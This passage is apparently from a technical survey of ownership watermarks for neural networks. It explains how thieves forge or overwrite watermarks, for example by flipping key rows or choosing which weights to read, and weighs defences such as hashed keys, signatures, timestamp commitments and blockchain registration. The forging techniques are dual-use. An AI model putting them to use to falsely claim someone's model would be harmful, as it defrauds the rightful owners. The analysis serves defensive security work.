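The owner must have stored the marked weights, and an owner who embeds a different message for each licensee must store every version. The judge receives complete models and secret keys from both sides, so Yao and colleagues assume the judge is fully trusted. The judge must also believe that the owner's copy is older, because anyone who can erase a watermark can later produce a copy with a single watermark.

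The argument fails when the thief has erased the owner's watermark, as happened when an attack on the basic scheme used 1,000 times the owner's embedding strength. Each party's copy then contains only that party's message, so either could have made its copy by overwriting the other's.

It also fails when the thief forges a key, because a forged key works on the owner's stored copy too. The table shows which messages a judge would find in each case.

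| What the thief did | Thief's copy | Owner's stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded a new watermark, and the old one survived | Both messages | Owner's message |
| Embedded a new watermark, and the old one was lost | Thief's message | Owner's message |
| Forged a key for the unchanged weights | Both messages | Both messages |

### Forging a key for fixed weights

Forging a watermark by adjusting a key to fit the weights is far easier than embedding one by adjusting the weights to fit a key, because each row of the forged key only has to give a projection with the right sign.

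The earlier example ended with the averaged weights w = (0.27, 0.29, −0.19, −0.11), from which the owner's key reads 1 0. Suppose a thief wants to read 0 1 instead. The thief draws two random rows, and whenever a row gives the wrong bit, reverses all its signs:

| Random row | Projection | Bit wanted | Row in the forged key | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.21, reads 1 | 0 | (−1, −0.5, −0.5, −1) | −0.21, reads 0 |
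| (−0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) | −0.09, reads 0 | 1 | (0.5, −1, −1, −0.5) | 0.09, reads 1 |

For a 256-bit message, the thief would have to reverse about 128 rows. Some projections would be close to zero, so those bits might flip if the weights changed later. The thief can prevent this by adding a multiple of w to each row that should read 1 and subtracting it from each row that should read 0. Adding 2w to the last row in the table raises its projection from 0.09 to 0.50.

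Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged keys for the watermarking method of Uchida and colleagues by freezing the network's weights and training the key with the same embedding regularizer. Forging a 256-bit watermark took about 50 iterations and 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, and required no training data. The forged watermark had no bit errors, even after the network was fine-tuned on two other image datasets.

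Yao and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet-18. The table gives the bit error rates of the counterfeit watermarks, so a low rate means the forgery succeeded.

| Training data | Basic scheme | VoteMark | GreedyMark | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 49.3% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0% | 47.2% | 50.6% |

The last two columns come from a much weaker test. Yao and colleagues optimised a key for the basic scheme and VoteMark, but for GreedyMark and NeuralMark they only checked ten random counterfeit watermarks. Random watermarks should match about half of the bits under any scheme, so the case for NeuralMark rests on its design. GreedyMark has no key to adjust, so a thief can't choose the message, but anyone who knows the public rule can read the owner's message and claim it. The 2020 review lists this as a form of forging that works when nothing ties the message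 to its owner.

A judge can't rely on a forged key looking unusual. Fan and colleagues found that the entries of their forged and genuine keys had almost the same distribution. The projections did differ, but the usual check uses only their signs. A careful thief could remove even that difference. The thief would draw a random key, work out which averaged weights an embedding under that key would produce, and rotate the key until those weights line up with the real ones. Rotation preserves the entries' bell-curve distribution and the overlaps between the rows.

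Forging can even make the owner's stored copies count as evidence against the owner. Guo and colleagues suggest that the rightful owner is whoever can produce the unmarked original. But embedding only partly changes the weights, so a key forged for the marked weights can also work on the unmarked ones. In the FFDNet layer, the estimated variances of the filter averages before and after embedding imply a cosine of about 0.56 between the two sets of averages. If each row of the forged key gives a projection three standard deviations from zero on the marked weights, the key will extract the thief's watermark from the unmarked weights with an error rate of only about 2%. The owner's key extracts no watermark from the unmarked weights, so the thief's watermark would appear to be older.

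Fan and colleagues also prove that a thief can always forge a watermark if the network's performance does not depend on it. Their proof assumes that the thief can search freely for a key, so it does not cover schemes that restrict which keys are valid. In *FedSOV*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023) explain why such a search succeeds when the key is a matrix. Each bit sets one condition on a row with M free entries, so infinitely many rows satisfy it. (Their worked example with four weights and four bits gives the opposite message if multiplied as printed, and works only if the key's rows and columns are exchanged.)

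As a remedy, Fan and colleagues propose designing the network to work badly without a secret "passport". Yang and colleagues cite a later attack that forged several valid passports using a small training set.

### Deriving the message from the key

NeuralMark requires the message to be the hash of the key. The judge checks that enough bits match and that hashing the key gives the claimed message. A thief who adjusts the key to fit the weights also changes the message unpredictably, so the only known way to forge a watermark is to try keys at random. Each attempt has a negligible chance of meeting the binomial threshold.

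The hash must cover everything the claimant can choose. Yao and colleagues show that a thief who can freely choose which weights to read can pass both checks without embedding anything. The thief uses the identity matrix as the key, so that each extracted bit is the sign of a single weight, and hashes the key to get a message. The thief then selects a positive weight for every 1 in the message and a negative weight for every 0. NeuralMark prevents this by using the message to select the weights.

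Letting a claimant undo an alleged reshuffling of the weights before the judge reads the watermark creates a similar loophole. A layer with 64 input channels has about 2^296 possible channel orders, so a very large number of them would pass the test by chance. Finding such an order may be hard, but the judge should still work out the order by a fixed rule, such as matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in a stored copy.

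A valid hash shows that the claimant did not construct the key from the weights, but not who the claimant is or when they embedded the watermark. A thief can draw a new key, hash it and embed the result by retraining, and the judge will then find two valid watermarks.

The owner can include their name in the watermark by hashing the name together with the key. Someone who learns the key during a dispute then can't present the watermark as their own, because the hash was computed from the owner's name. Yao and colleagues describe this option but leave it out of their experiments.

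Yang and colleagues go further with FedSOV, which uses digital signatures to prove ownership of networks that several parties train together. Each party has a private key and a matching public key, and the watermark message is the hash of all the public keys. To prove ownership, a party signs a random text from the verifier with its private key, which it never reveals. The signature shows that the claimant is one of the parties whose public keys went into the message, and the verifier learns nothing that would help to impersonate them.

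The matrix that reads the message is public in this scheme, which makes overwriting easier. A thief who embeds the hash of another public key acts on the same projections as the owners did. The original message should therefore fall to chance, as GreedyMark's did. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, but they report no test with a second message. The random noise needed to make the watermark unacceptable lowered accuracy by at least 14 percentage points. But noise is an inefficient attack when the matrix is known. The interference model predicts that a random shift must be about 0.83 times the margin to raise the error rate above 11.3% in the layer with M = 576, while a shift aimed at 30 chosen bits needs to be only about 0.23 times the margin.

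Their analysis also shows that tolerating errors helps the forger. If the judge accepts e wrong bits, a thief can change e bits in the stolen network and then look for a public key whose hash differs from the original message in up to 2e positions. For a 256-bit message and a limit of 2^−128, the judge could therefore accept only 14 wrong bits (a bit error rate of 5.5%) instead of 29. For a 2,048-bit message, the judge could accept an error rate of up to 17.9%. These limits apply only if the thief can't change more than e bits, and a successful overwriting attack would change more.

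### Proving when the key existed

The owner can also commit to the key before anyone else sees the weights. The owner puts the key, the message, the reading procedure and a random number in a file, hashes the file, and has a timestamping service sign the hash with the date. The hash reveals nothing about the key, but the owner can't change the file later without changing the hash. In a dispute, the owner discloses the file and the judge recomputes the hash.

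Wang and Kerschbaum rely on this step to make RIGA unforgeable, and describe it as separate from the watermarking algorithm. RIGA needs it because a thief could train an extractor network to return any message from the stolen weights. Their formal definition of unforgeability covers whether an attacker can learn the owner's key from the weights, but a thief can forge a watermark without that key.

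If the owner's key is dated before the model's release, no outsider fitted it to the weights, so the judge can use the binomial formula. The date does not show when the owner embedded the watermark. A thief could commit to a random key today, steal a model next year and embed a watermark under that key by retraining. The thief's key would then have an earlier date than the owner's, and both keys would be genuine.

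The owner can close this gap by also committing to a hash of the marked weights, which a thief can't do before obtaining them. The argument from stored copies then works again. The judge accepts only keys dated before the model left the owner's control, and tests both parties' keys on the owner's dated copy. The thief's key, chosen without knowledge of those weights, should get about half of its bits wrong, while the owner's key recovers the owner's message. An insider who had the weights before the owner's commitment could still forge a key in time, so the owner should commit before sharing the model with contractors or licensees.

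Dated weights are useful even if the thief has erased the watermark, because the judge can compare them directly with the suspect network's weights. A stolen copy will usually be much closer to the dated weights than an independently trained network would be, unless the thief has rearranged or rescaled the copy's weights.

### Registering the watermark on a ledger

Kuribayashi and colleagues propose using a blockchain to date watermarks. The owner registers a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on a public ledger, and embeds its 256-bit identification number in the network as the watermark message. If a judge finds two watermarks in a network, the judge can check the ledger to see which token is older. Nobody can easily change the order of entries, so the judge does not have to trust either party's records.

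The ledger proves when someone registered a token, but not when they embedded its number in a network. A thief who already has an old token can embed its number in a newly stolen model and appear to be the first owner. The number alone may not identify the token, because the standard guarantees that it is unique only within the contract that issued it. The watermark would have to encode both the number and the contract's address, for instance as a hash.

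Registration does not prevent forging either. In the scheme by Kuribayashi and colleagues, the key selects 3,307 weights, and each weight's size determines its symbol. If a judge accepts a plain list of positions as the key, a thief can pick 32 large weights and 3,275 small ones in an order that encodes the thief's own token number, without changing the network. The judge should instead require a short seed from which a fixed public procedure generates the positions. Kuribayashi and colleagues rate their scheme as resistant to overwriting but did not test a second embedding.

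An owner who uses a ledger therefore needs two entries. The token has to exist before training because its number is the message the watermark carries, but the marked weights can be hashed only afterwards. The owner should first register the token and commit to the key, then embed the watermark, and then record the hash of the marked weights before anyone else receives the model.
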